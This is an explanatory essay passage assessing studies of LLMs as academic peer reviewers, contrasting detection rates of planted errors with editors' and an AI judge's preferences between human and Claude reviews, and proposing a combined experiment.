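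LLMs found up to 99% of the errors in one October study and at most 60.5% in another, plausibly because the types of error differed. The medical papers contained 14 standard types, including problems with how patients were assigned to groups and with ethical approval, and a model could look for these by going through the usual checklist for clinical trials item by item. Hamroun's flaws were specific to each article's field. The two studies also used different sets of models, so the errors may not explain the whole difference. A model that works through a checklist could also produce many false alarms, but the news reports on the medical study don't give a false-alarm rate.

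### Why editors can prefer a review that misses the flaw

King and Worthington's study, also from October 2026, seems much more favorable to LLM reviewers. They took 124 papers that university staff had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics for detailed feedback on drafts. They compared the 134 human reviews of these papers with reviews by Claude Opus 4.8.

GPT-5.5, the AI judge, preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals also ranked ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. If each editor ranked all ten pairs, that is 26 of 30 judgments. The preference is clear, but it covers only ten papers, and the three judgments of the same pair aren't independent.

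The study planted no flaws, so it has no detection rate. A preference between two reviews can't replace a detection rate, because an editor can't see what a review has missed. Suppose one review of the hospital paper makes fifteen accurate suggestions about its theory, figures and wording, but overlooks that some patients were in both the training and the test data. The other makes three suggestions and catches this error. An editor who hasn't checked the data will probably prefer the first review, because it is more thorough on everything the editor can see. One of the AI judge's rankings compared the two reviews without the paper, so it couldn't account for an error that one review overlooked unless the other mentioned it.

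The instructions to the human reviewers also favoured broad advice over finding decisive flaws. rapidPeer asks reviewers for comprehensive, constructive comments to help the author revise, and tells them not to focus on whether the paper is good enough for a particular journal. Claude received the same guidelines in one of the two versions of the test. A study of how well reviewers protect a journal from unsound papers would have used different instructions.

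King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the papers and report that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. This provides evidence about false alarms, which Litvak's benchmark lacks, and suggests that Opus 4.8 didn't win by reporting nonexistent problems. But a review whose claims are all correct can still miss the most important error.

In *The Machine Starts*, the political scientist Paul Musgrave calls the study interesting but argues that it overclaims and doesn't substantiate its headline findings. He also had Claude Opus 5.5 review the paper using the researchers' prompt, and it recommended major revision. LLMs often recommend major revision, so this is weak evidence against the paper.

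King and Worthington cite two other comparisons of human and AI reviews, which had different results. In a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The studies used different models, reviewers and criteria, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

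Testers could measure preference and detection in the same experiment. They would plant one serious flaw in each draft, collect human and AI reviews of it, and ask editors which review they preferred. Then they would tell the editors about the flaw and ask again. If many editors changed their minds, their first preference would have been a poor guide to which reviewer had found the flaw.
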